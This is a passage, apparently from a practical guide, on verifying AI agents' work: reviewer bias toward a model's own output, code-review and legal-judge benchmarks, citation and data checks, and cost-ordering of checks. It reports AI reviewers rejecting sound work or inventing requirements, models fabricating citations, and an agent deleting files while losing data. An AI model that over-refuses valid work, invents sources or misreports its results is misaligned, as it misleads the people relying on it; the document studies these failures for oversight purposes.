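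If a judge can't tell which answer is better, hiding the author's name won't help, but a reviewer with different strengths might.

### How labels change the verdict

A model's verdict can change when only the apparent source of the work changes. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The judges gave an average score of about 4.9 to selections labelled as their own and 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them.

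Where the work appears in a conversation can matter more. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check it. They also presented the same statement, word for word, in a user message, a tool's output or stored memory. The models explicitly rejected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from outside, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the arithmetic mistakes in its own reasoning, but rejected 87 percent of them when they appeared as stored memory.

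The models' final answers didn't improve, because they had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. But if a reviewer notices a problem and doesn't report it, that still counts as a miss. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) had already found the same blind spot across many models. Making the models continue with a word such as "Wait" reduced it by 89 percent on average.

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models write fixes for real software problems and then rate how likely each fix was to be correct. They measured how well the ratings separated fixes that passed the tests from fixes that failed, using AUROC, a scale on which 1 means that every passing fix got a higher rating than every failing one and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ratings scored 0.99 when the model saw the fix in a fresh context, 0.92 when it had written the fix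 in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The models mostly overrated the fixes that were wrong.

Simply telling a model that it had written the fix made little difference in that study, whereas Chae and colleagues' labels changed the scores. A likely reason is that a model can check a code fix against the problem it is meant to solve, but the quality of a set of story ingredients is a matter of opinion.

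These experiments are stronger evidence for using fresh contexts than the small difference Song found between sessions. They also suggest presenting the work as material from the user and leaving out who wrote it, which takes no extra effort.

### Whether to use a different model

The company Quilt argues on its blog that a model with a fresh context forgets the work but keeps the habits it learned in training, so using a second model family is an inexpensive precaution. The lower overlap in Song's experiment supports this. The benefit may depend on the type of work. Every model from another company did better than Claude on tutorials that Claude had written. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 42.1 percent on these, compared with 24.5 percent for a fresh Claude session. For code, the fresh Claude session was slightly ahead, with 40.7 percent to 37.2.

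A different model can also introduce new mistakes. In Song's experiment, about 9 percent of the false alarms from other companies' models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer said that a real feature or tool connected with Claude didn't exist.

The larger objection is that switching providers often means using a weaker reviewer. GPT-5.5 added nothing in Sion and April's study, and the eight reviewers in Zhou's test differed by up to 15 in how many of the 47 defects they found, far more than any benefit that researchers have clearly traced to independence. Zhou also ran five trials in which the coding agent and the reviewer were both from OpenAI. The reviewer rejected an average of 2.8 submissions per trial, compared with 1.6 to 2.8 for agents from other companies, so it showed no sign of being more lenient toward an agent from its own provider.

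It makes sense to choose the first reviewer based on the share of defects it catches and how many false alarms it raises, even if it is the model that did the work. If the budget allows a second review, a different model of similar ability is a reasonable choice. A team can test that choice by planting defects and counting how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches.

Adding more agents is less promising if none of them is responsible for the outcome. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines teams of cooperating agents that developers had individually trained to behave well, and describes diffusion of responsibility as one way such teams can still go wrong. It concludes, much as Naumov and Tao did in 2025, that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent this. The study is about alignment rather than bug detection, but a team of reviewers could easily have the same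 problem.

### Code-review benchmarks

Recent benchmarks suggest that review products miss most of the defects in large changes. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 known defects in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. It gave those pull requests to nine review systems and had three AI judges decide whether any comment identified the defect.

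The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. They had the model criticise and revise its own review before submitting it, which improved the detection rate of all four models in the study. GPT-5.2 found 46 percent of the most severe defects and 27 percent of the medium ones.

Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1 percent of the defects, although the judges rated 78 percent of its comments as useful. A team that chose a reviewer because its comments seemed helpful could easily get one that rarely finds serious problems.

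*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and the open-source PR-Agent, which found about 40 percent of the issues in its collection.

Neither figure is a general miss rate. The projects' own reviewers had missed the defects in CR-Bench-v2, so these defects are probably harder to find than average. Each pull request has only one labelled defect, and finding another doesn't count towards the detection rate. The benchmark can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate either, because it has no defect-free pull requests. The models tested are older than the current ones.

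The judges also add some uncertainty. On a sample of 60 review comments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of three expert developers 72 percent of the time. Agreement among the developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. All three AI judges tended to rank the systems in the same order but gave them different scores, so Pereira and colleagues advise comparing systems only when the same judge has scored them.

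### Judging small functions

With small functions and a clear requirement, the pattern reverses, and false alarms become the main problem. Jin and Chen gave five models correct and faulty versions of short programs and asked whether each met its description. The models couldn't run anything. Each model worked under three different prompts. One asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a corrected program as well if the model rejected the code. These are the error rates for three of the models on the HumanEval problems:

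| Model | Error | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Misses | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | False alarms | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | Misses | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | False alarms | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Misses | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | False alarms | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

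When asked for more than a verdict, the models usually missed fewer faulty programs but rejected more correct ones. On another set of problems, asking GPT-4o for an explanation as well as a verdict cut its misses from 19 to 0 but raised its false alarms from 184 to 451. These models are old, and current ones probably do better, but a recent model still rejected more than half of the sound work in Zhou's test.

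In nearly half of its explanations for false alarms, the model claimed broadly that the logic was wrong, often without an example that anyone could check. In another 14 percent, it invented a requirement. In 13 percent, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as `<` in place of `≤`, where the code was right. A reviewer might therefore object to the refund function's comparison even after someone had changed it to `>=`, which is another reason to ask for the exact input that fails.

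Jin and Chen propose a similar use for the model's corrected program. They run the original and the correction on the same tests, and if the original passes, they treat the model's rejection of it as suspect.

Repeated rounds of review cause further errors. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) describes models that kept reporting a defect after a later change had fixed it, because they relied on old comments or outdated code. Others stopped tracking a half-fixed defect once they focused on newer changes. A reviewer in a fresh context doesn't see the old comments, but someone has to give it a list of the problems still open.

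### Variation between runs

One review is a sample of what the model might have reported. In three runs of the same review on the same material, Song's fresh Claude sessions found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors. Zhou's reviewer let only one defect through, and it rejected the identical change in both later runs.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation for security reviews. Claude models in five configurations scanned ten small JavaScript projects five times each, and the study compared their findings with those of Snyk's own rule-based scanner. Snyk sells that scanner, so the comparison measures agreement with a product, not accuracy.

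When a model reported a problem that the scanner had also found, it usually did so in every run. Of 158 such findings, 134 appeared in all five runs. The models' other 161 findings were much less stable, with 80 appearing in only one run and 22 in all five. A developer who ran the review twice would therefore have seen two different lists.

At its medium setting, Claude Opus 4.6 produced five extra findings, each of which appeared at least twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 60 at the same setting, and 37 of them appeared only once.

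A finding that recurs isn't necessarily right. In one project, all 25 runs, across every model, reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. They were wrong, because the function only printed the query. In another project, all 25 runs reported the same kind of weakness in code that did send its query to a database. That finding was probably right, and Snyk's scanner had missed the problem. Misses can also be consistent. In the largest project, all five runs of one model missed every place where the scanner had found that an attacker could reach files outside the intended folder.

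Repeating a review can still be worthwhile. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler describes running an AI review of her dashboard's structure a second time, without the context of the first run. The second review found an issue that the first had missed, and she recommends running such a review more than once when the result matters.

Repeating a review gains less each time, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found when it pooled repeated readings of the same code. False alarms also add up. If a reviewer has a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm on a sound change, and each run is independent, five runs will produce at least one false alarm 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). A report of how many more defects a reviewer catches in five runs should therefore include the false alarms from all five.

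## Checking reports, data and research

A reader can match a report's claims to the agent's records, test some of them with a program and ask a model about the rest, but can't run the report as the shop can run its refund function. Data tables and research answers need the same mix of checks, but with different programs.

### Tracing a citation to its source

An agent that writes a report from web pages usually leaves a log of the pages it opened. If a cited page isn't in the log, the agent may have cited it from memory, so the reader should check that citation first. Some systems also keep the agents' plan, research notes and list of verified web addresses. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation errors, people checked sentences from reports against these records. According to the study's instructions, the writing agent may have reworded a note, so a search for the exact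 words can fail. Each note also has its own source numbering, so source 3 may refer to different sources in different notes.

A program can then request every link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that 5 to 18 percent of the links from ten models and research agents didn't work. Some had once been real pages, but 3 to 13 percent of all the links had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. A reader can look up a vanished page in the archive, but an invented address leaves the claim without a source. The archive is incomplete, though, so a missing copy doesn't prove that the page was invented.

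Link checkers also raise false alarms, because many academic publishers block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of blocked pages in a real browser, 99.7 percent were live. A checker should therefore record a blocked page as unknown.

Agents can run the same check while they write. Three models given a link-checking tool cut their share of dead links from 5–16 percent to under 1 percent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

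A working link may still lead to the wrong place. Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen* ("Embarrassing for the whole consulting industry") describes an Accenture report on AI in African agriculture. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for finding invented sources, rejected 15 of the report's 89 sources. Three of those led only to organisations' home pages, and another named a journal that doesn't appear in Crossref or OpenAlex, two databases of research publications. The report also ranked Ghana 47th in an index of governments' readiness for AI, but its actual rank is 141st. According to TechRadar's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, GPTZero's software found the suspect sources and a person then checked each one. Accenture blames human error and denies that AI invented the sources.

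A program should look up a citation's title, authors, journal and year together, because a real author's name doesn't show that the study exists. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under the names of real researchers.

### One sentence, checked step by step

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Suppose an agent's report links to their paper and contains this sentence:

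> A study from October 2026 found that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems, a "near-perfect accuracy of 98%", so AI agents can now do physics research by themselves.

| Step | Result | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the paper in the agent's log | The agent opened it before writing | The agent had the source, though it may have misread it |
| Request the link and compare the title and date | The paper is there, dated October 2026 | The source exists and the date is right |
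| Search the paper for the quoted words | They are in the abstract | The quotation is accurate |
| Recompute the percentage | 49 ÷ 50 = 98% | The two figures agree |
| Ask a model whether the paper supports each claim | It supports the score but not the conclusion | The last part of the sentence has no support |

A sentence can pass every rule-based check and still be wrong. Chandra and colleagues state that skill at solving well-defined problems doesn't imply skill at research, because someone first has to choose a good question and turn it into a calculation.

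The model should receive the relevant passage, so that it doesn't answer from memory:

```
Claim: "AI agents can now do physics research by themselves."
Passage: <the paper's discussion of what the results imply>

Does the passage support the claim? Answer "supported",
"contradicted" or "not settled by this passage".
Quote the words that decide it.
```

A program can then check that the quoted words appear in the passage. A person who doubts the verdict needs to read only those words.

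None of these steps shows that the paper itself is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

Citations fail most often at the step that needs a model, which is checking whether the cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used a program to extract each claim and its links from reports by 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the facts in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. The failure rates probably overstate the number of false statements, because the judge failed any claim it was uncertain about and a link at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence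 before it.

More searching reduced the share of a report's claims that its sources supported. When GPT-5.4 could use its tools only twice per report, the sources supported 79 percent of its claims. With a limit of 150 uses, they supported 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 percent. Nearly all the links still worked and were still relevant, so even a long list of such sources doesn't remove the need to check whether they support the claims.

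### Counts, checksums and reconciliation

Suppose the shop asks an agent to turn a year of payment records into a table of refunds by month. The records contain 1,000 refunds worth $84,300. The agent's table covers 988 refunds worth $83,100, and its log lists 12 records worth $1,200 that it removed as duplicates.

| Check | How it works | Result for the refund table | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
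| Checksum | A program computes a short code from a file's contents before and after the work | The codes match, so the agent didn't alter the payment records | Any mistake in the table |
| Count | The checker accounts for every record | 988 + 12 = 1,000 | One refund lost and another counted twice |
| Reconciliation | The checker explains every difference between the input and output totals | 83,100 + 1,200 = 84,300 dollars | A refund in the wrong month |
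| Recomputation | The checker gets the result by another method, such as a spreadsheet | The monthly totals match | A wrong rule that both methods use |

Someone should also read the 12 removed records, because two equal refunds to the same customer may both be genuine.

The refund defect can also occur here. Suppose the shop also asks how many refunds needed approval, and the table has 40 refunds above 500 dollars and six of exactly 500. An agent that counts only amounts above 500 will answer 40 instead of 46. Counts, checksums and totals won't reveal the mistake, and neither will a second calculation that copies the agent's rule. Whoever recomputes the figure should therefore take the rule from the requirement.

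When new software replaces an old system, Microsoft recommends comparing the two systems' results record by record, on test data that resembles real data in volume and variety. This produces a list of the records that differ, which is easier to act on than a total that is slightly off.

### The 474 deleted notes

*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes a clean-up in July 2026 in which an agent gathered the bookmarks from a folder of personal notes into one table and deleted 474 files. The owner counted the deletions, opened four files that the agent had deliberately kept, compared about eight of the table's 723 rows with the original notes, and found no discrepancies.

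Later that night, a separately written program extracted the links again and found 196 missing. The original program had taken only the first link from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. The version history still held the deleted files, so the owner could restore what was missing, which brought the table to 919 rows.

The rows in the owner's sample all came from notes with one link, which the faulty program handled correctly. A larger sample, or even all 723 rows, could have passed as well, because the links missing from the table had no rows to check.

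Sampling the output can reveal rows that are wrong or invented, but a reviewer should also sample the input to look for what is missing. If all 90 notes were among the 474 deleted files, a random sample of eight files would have had about an 82 percent chance of including at least one. The owner would then have had to look for every link in each note in the sample. To support a claim that nothing was lost, a program should compare the whole input with the output.

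A check that compares only counts can miss errors. The article includes an exercise with five made-up notes, two of which contain the same link. If a converter drops one of those two notes, the number of distinct links stays the same. In another faulty version, a wrong link replaces a right one and every count stays the same. The exercise's checker catches both errors by comparing each note and its link with a list written in advance. It also checks the text of notes worth keeping, such as a reminder to bring a printed map.

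Splitting work between agents can leave a similar gap. The same night, the owner had eight agents convert eight projects to a new format, and all eight truthfully reported success. But none of them had updated the shared tracking document with all eight results, because each was avoiding the others' work.

Microsoft checks that everything mentioned in the documentation of old software exists in the code, and that everything in the code appears in the documentation.

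### Legal documents with dozens of criteria

Microsoft advises asking an expert to confirm or correct each business rule that the agent extracted, rather than to read 2,500 words and judge whether they are correct. Checking each rule takes about as long and produces a usable result.

Legal benchmarks divide documents in a similar way. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one that Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, published in May 2026. In one task, an agent has to write a memo about contracts that change when a company gets a new owner. The memo has to meet 57 criteria about nine issues hidden in the documents. For one criterion, it has to point out that an exclusive licence would stop being exclusive. *Parthenon Law* (2026) gives 57 as the median number of criteria per task.

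A model judges each criterion as a pass or a fail, and the memo passes only if it meets all of them. Grupen and colleagues argue that a memo that identifies eight of ten risks isn't 80 percent useful, because a risk it missed could change the terms of the deal.

Judging every criterion in its own model call is expensive, since each call includes the agent's work again. Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, looked for savings on 40 tasks with 2,348 criteria. They used Claude Opus 4.7, judging one criterion at a time, as the standard. Judging a task's whole list in a single call cut the cost by about a factor of ten but reduced agreement with that standard. Cheaper models saved more, but they varied a lot in how often they passed a criterion that Opus had failed:

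| Judge | One criterion per call | Whole list in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with a stricter prompt | 9.5% | 14.2% |

The stricter prompt contained instructions for DeepSeek to split each criterion into parts and to be cautious when information was unclear. Trivedy and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek costs 60 to 1,000 times less than the most capable models.

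Wrong passes matter most when a document has to meet every criterion. If a memo omits just one of 57 points, the verdict on it may depend on one judgement, which Haiku would get wrong about a third to half of the time. But these rates measure disagreement with Opus, which can also be wrong. Even GPT-5.5 disagreed with Opus on 4.3 percent of the criteria, perhaps because some were vague.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen et al., 2026) compared model judges with lawyers. On 341 judgements, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4 percent of the time, while the attorneys agreed with one another 83.4 percent of the time. This comparison favours the model, because a majority is more consistent than one person. If all three attorneys judged every item, the 83.4 percent figure implies that each agreed with the majority about 92 percent of the time, counting their own vote. GPT-5.4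 therefore comes close to an individual attorney but isn't clearly better.

Drozdov and colleagues checked the citations separately. In 4.3 percent of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed this check. In one example, Kimi K2.6 met all the criteria without citing any legal authority.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on Harvey's benchmark, using tasks that Harvey keeps private. The best model in November, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3 percent of the criteria but completed 27.1 percent of the tasks. If each task had 57 criteria and the model missed them independently, it would have completed about 12 percent of the tasks (0.963⁵⁷), so the missed criteria are probably concentrated in particular tasks.

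Some failures came from the grading. Until Vals AI fixed the software that read the files, the judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word documents, so they couldn't assess insertions and deletions. Harvey also removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met. Anyone who sets up a model judge should read the exact text it receives and test the criteria on a document known to be good.

### When the reference answer is wrong

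Checking a research answer against an expert's solution can mislead, because experts make mistakes too. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Correcting those errors raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50.

Errors like these can distort a whole field's results. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks:

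| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
| Real mistake by the model | 19 | 6% |

On four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Faulty questions are especially common among those, so the shares don't apply to every answer that a grader rejects.

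Most of the grader errors came from fixed rules. In one problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth, of weight P, rests on top. The reference answer for the tension in the rope was √6P/18, and the model's answer was P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the grader compared how the formulas were written and gave the model zero.

Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem by adding specific values to each question, so that the answer was a number a program could compare, rather than a formula. They decided against a model judge because it could introduce its own errors. Two questions still turned out to allow more than one convention, so the grading key had to include the different answers that resulted.

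A program can also produce wrong reference answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax benchmark whose reference answers were generated by a program that did not apply an instruction that one amount could never go below zero. Applying the instruction changed 27 of the 300 answers.

People who write reference answers can catch some mistakes by showing their work. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) asked contributors to write out full solutions, although it didn't use them for grading. Several contributors found mistakes in their own questions while doing so. Any question that no model had solved went back to its author for another look.

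Checking only the answers that disagree with the reference can raise a model's score but never lower it, because nobody re-examines a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference. A fair audit should also include a random sample of the answers marked correct.

### Whether models should verify other models

The argument against using models as verifiers is that a second model can misread a source, accept an invented citation or see support that isn't there, and it may share the first model's errors. Many of the questions also have exact answers. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a quotation occurs in a document. If the code gets it wrong, a programmer can find the faulty rule, whereas a model's mistake may be hard to explain.

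An objection to fixed rules is that they can't judge meaning. They passed the false sentence about physics research and failed the correct formula for the rope. A program can compare Ghana's rank in a report with its rank in an index, but a person or a model first has to recognise that the two numbers describe the same thing. When Ansari and colleagues rescored the benchmarks, they used a model to decide whether two answers were equivalent.

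Both arguments are right, but about different questions. Programs should check links, quotations, dates and sums. It is also worth rewriting a question so that a program can check the answer, as Chandra and colleagues did. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim usually takes judgement, and a program that only looks for matching words will often get it wrong.

The objection about shared errors is strongest when the second model answers from memory. A model given the passage can rely less on its training, though it can still misread. Drozdov and colleagues' comparison with attorneys shows that the rate of misreading can be measured, and the results for Haiku show why using an untested judge is risky. If the model can't decide, or a mistake would be serious, a person should read the passage.

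## Which checks to run, in what order, and when to stop

Running every check on every piece of work would often cost more than the work is worth. The three tiers differ in what they cost, what a pass proves and how they tend to go wrong:

| | Evidence at hand | Deterministic check | Model review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | Nothing | From a minute for one test to a permanent monitoring system | A few sentences of instructions |
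| Cost to run | Mostly a person's attention | From almost nothing to hours of computing | About 5 cents to 25 dollars |
| Time | Minutes for the refund report, hours for 2,500 words about a COBOL module | Milliseconds for one test, about 8 hours for 1,000 mutants with a 30-second test suite | About 90 seconds to 20 minutes |
| What a pass proves | The records support the report's claims | The work follows the rule for the inputs tried, or for every input if the check is a proof | One reviewer found nothing to report in one run |
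| Typical miss | Behaviour that nobody ran. In SpecBench, Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones | An input nobody chose, or a wrong expected result. One builder's own tests missed 15% of planted faults | A defect in a large change. The best systems found about a third of those in CR-Bench-v2 |
| Typical false alarm | No record of something that did happen. About 9% of the alarms from Yang and colleagues' detector were wrong | A flaky test, a missing package or a wrong test. Suites with a few wrong tests blocked 8 of 15 correct programs | A complaint about something nobody asked for. Zhou's reviewer rejected 40 of 69 sound changes |

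These figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough. A cheap check can also be expensive relative to the work it checks. *Sherlock* (2025), which studies where to place checks in multi-step agent workflows, reports that a single verifier can multiply the cost of producing an output by up to 53.2 and the time by up to 28.9.

### The cheapest order

Suppose the shop puts each piece of work through three gates and stops at the first rejection, so it doesn't pay for later gates on rejected work. These prices and rates are invented:

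| Gate | Cost | Share of work rejected | Cost ÷ share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that compares the agent's report with its logs | $0.05 | 7% | 0.71 |
| Slow test run, including mutation testing | $4 | 10% | 40 |
| Model review | $1 | 20% | 5 |

To find the cheapest order, take any two gates, A and B, with costs c and rejection rates q. If the gates reject work independently, the expected cost per piece is

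A before B: c_A + (1 − q_A)c_B

B before A: c_B + (1 − q_B)c_A

Running A before B is cheaper when q_A × c_B is greater than q_B × c_A, or in other words when

c_A ÷ q_A < c_B ÷ q_B

The same comparison works for any two neighbouring gates in a longer sequence, because swapping them doesn't change how much work reaches the gates after them. The cheapest order therefore sorts the gates by this ratio, lowest first. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), researchers in different fields discovered the rule independently, two in 1960 and another in 1969.

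The shop should run the script, then the model review, then the slow test run, which costs an average of $3.96 per piece of work. Putting the test run before the review would raise the average to $4.61. A cheap model review can therefore come before a slow mutation run, as it does in Böckeler's set-up, but a build or a few fast tests should normally come before both.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a similar sequence in a system where AI models rewrite another model's instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts. The system first runs simple mechanical checks, which take almost no computation, then has a model review the proposed change, which takes about 10,000 tokens, and finally runs the full set of test cases, which takes tens of millions. A change that passes the model's review must still go through the full run. Six of the 13 changes that the system rejected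 or reversed had passed both the mechanical checks and the model's review, but then did worse on the test cases. One of them reduced the pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

The rule can also use minutes instead of dollars. If waiting is the main concern, the shop can run all three gates at once, which costs $5.05 every time but takes only as long as the slowest gate. The agent also gets all the objections together. If the gates stop at the first rejection, the agent may fix one problem and then discover another.

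### False alarms and overlapping checks

Under the rule, every rejection counts as a saving, but a false alarm saves nothing if someone overturns it, because the shop still pays for the next gate. Sound work then goes through all the gates regardless of their order, so only correct rejections save money. The shop should therefore divide each gate's cost by the share of all work that the gate correctly rejects.

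Suppose 20 percent of the work is defective. The script catches 30 percent of the defects that reach it, the test run 50 percent and the review 40 percent. They wrongly reject 1, 2 and 15 percent of sound work, respectively. These invented rates would produce rejection rates close to those in the table. The script would correctly reject 6 percent of all work, the test run 10 percent and the review 8 percent. That gives ratios of 0.83, 40 and 12.5, so the order stays the same.

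If the review caught only 10 percent of defects and raised as many false alarms as before, it should come after the test run. It would still reject 14 percent of all work, so the original rule would give it a ratio of 7. But it would correctly reject only 2 percent of all work, so its corrected ratio would be 50.

The original ratio is the right one if nobody overturns false alarms and the agent redoes everything a gate rejects, starting again from the beginning. Each attempt then has the same chance of passing all the gates, whatever their order, provided new attempts are no better or worse than earlier ones. Neither ratio shows whether a gate is worth having. For example, a gate that rejected everything would do very well on the original ratio.

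Checks can also overlap. Suppose the test run would catch every defect that the review catches. Running the review first would save a 4-dollar test run on 8 percent of the work, or an average of 32 cents per piece. The review costs a dollar per piece, so the shop should leave the review out.

*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews research on more complicated cases. When test results depend on one another, finding the best order is NP-complete, meaning no known method does it quickly for many tests. One algorithm guarantees a cost of at most four times the minimum. Three gates have only six possible orders, so a team can calculate the cost of each from records of past work.

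Some checks also have to run before others. A program has to build before its tests can run, and those tests have to pass before mutation testing can start. Microsoft warns that more advanced checks become less reliable when a team skips the basic ones. Other checks are more efficient to run together. For example, a linter, a type checker and unit tests can share one container.

Removing a stage that looks wasteful by itself can raise the average cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example with three models that cost 1, 2 and 100 units per request. Each request starts with the cheapest model and moves to the next one if a checker rejects the answer. The cheapest model succeeds on only 10 percent of requests, but the middle model would fail on those same requests, and they would then go to the most expensive one. Removing the cheapest model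 would therefore raise the average cost from 12.8 to 22 units.

### The chance of a defect after each pass

A pass lowers the chance that the work is defective, but rarely to zero. If d is the chance of a defect before the check, r the share of defects the check catches and f its false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

chance of a defect after a pass = d(1 − r) ÷ (d(1 − r) + (1 − d)(1 − f))

With the same invented rates, this is what happens to 1,000 pieces of work:

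| Stage | Defective pieces left | Sound pieces left | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |
| After the script | 140 | 792 | 15.0% |
| After the test run | 70 | 776 | 8.3% |
| After the model review | 42 | 660 | 6.0% |

About 1 in 17 pieces that pass all three checks are still defective. The checks also stop 140 of the 800 sound pieces (17.5 percent), most of them at the model review. Changing the order of the checks would change the intermediate rows but not the last.

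The calculation assumes that the review catches 40 percent of the remaining defects. The review may catch fewer if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the model that did the work, since AI models make many of the same mistakes. If it catches only 20 percent, 56 defective pieces remain and the chance of a defect is 7.8 percent. The review then lowers that chance by only half a percentage point but still stops 116 sound pieces.

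### Whether another check is worth paying for

In the same example, the review runs on 846 pieces of work and raises about 144 alarms, 28 of them correct. If reading each alarm takes 10 dollars' worth of someone's time, the total cost is about 2,290 dollars, or 82 dollars for each defect found. The review is worth running if a missed defect would cost more than that on average. With the reviewer that catches only 20 percent of defects, finding each defect costs about 154 dollars.

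Finding a defect costs much more when defects are rare. If only 2 percent of the work had been defective at the start, the review would raise about 51 false alarms for each correct one, and finding each defect would cost about 860 dollars.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, similarly found that checking with a model is worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where a person filters out the false alarms afterwards. Checking a citation with a model costs about a hundred times as much as using a rule-based tool. Letting the model search and use tools multiplied the cost by another two to five without a matching improvement.

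### Matching the checks to the risk

The harm a defect could do varies much more than the effort a check takes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems hand tasks to one another, lists three relevant characteristics of a task: how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo its effects, and how easy the result is to verify. Serious or irreversible harm justifies more checks. A computer can run most of the checks on work that is easy to test, while work that is hard to test needs more of an expert's time.

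Cloudflare applies this idea to its AI code reviews with fixed rules. Changes of up to 10 lines normally go to two agents, and changes of up to 100 lines go to four. Larger changes, and any change to security-related files, go to seven or more. In the system's first month, these three sizes of review cost an average of $0.20, $0.67 and $1.68 respectively, and the average across all reviews was $1.19.

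However, the number of lines changed is a poor measure of the harm a change can do. Replacing `>` with `>=` in the refund function changes only one line, so it would qualify for the cheapest review unless the rules listed the file as sensitive. A shop that copied this system should add its payment code to the list of sensitive files.

An agent reports that it fixed a typo, changing "recieved" to "received". If the word appears only in a comment or a message, a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, so reading the diff and running the usual automated build are enough. But if the program stores "recieved" as an order's status, the change could stop it from finding old orders. The shop should therefore choose its checks based on the diff rather than the agent's description.

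The refund rule needs more care because the shop may not get back money it has already paid out, even though restoring the old code takes only a minute. The rule is very easy to test. Someone at the shop should confirm the table of expected results, including the one for 500 dollars, and a clean run should then test the function against it. Mutation testing takes almost no time on such a small function, so it can run as well. Once the tests cover every amount near the limit, a model review adds little for the function itself but is more useful for the payment system around it.

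**An access-control change.** Suppose an agent changes the code that decides who counts as a manager. A defect could let any employee approve refunds or read customers' records, and nobody can undo the disclosure of private data. Testing is also harder because the rule has to hold for every kind of user and every route into the system, and the shop may not have a complete list of those routes.

This change justifies almost every available check: tests for each role and route, a security scan, a model review with access to the whole repository, and approval by a person who knows the system. Sion and April suggest that the evidence for an authorization rule should include tests that kill every mutant of its access checks, whereas a few example tests may be enough for a tool that formats text. They compare this with DO-178C, an aviation software standard that requires more verification where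 failure would be more serious.

Microsoft's most demanding check for generated code would also help here. It runs the old and new systems side by side on copies of live requests and compares the results. The shop could keep using the old code's decisions while logging every request for which the new code gave a different result. Someone would then examine those requests before the shop switched to the new code. This check finds differences only in situations that come up during the trial, so it wouldn't replace the tests.

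### How often to check during a long task

An agent that makes a mistake early in a long task may build hours of work on it. SE-ML's *Verification-First Engineering* recommends following every edit with the least resource-intensive check that could show it to be wrong. Checks that use more resources need to run less often.

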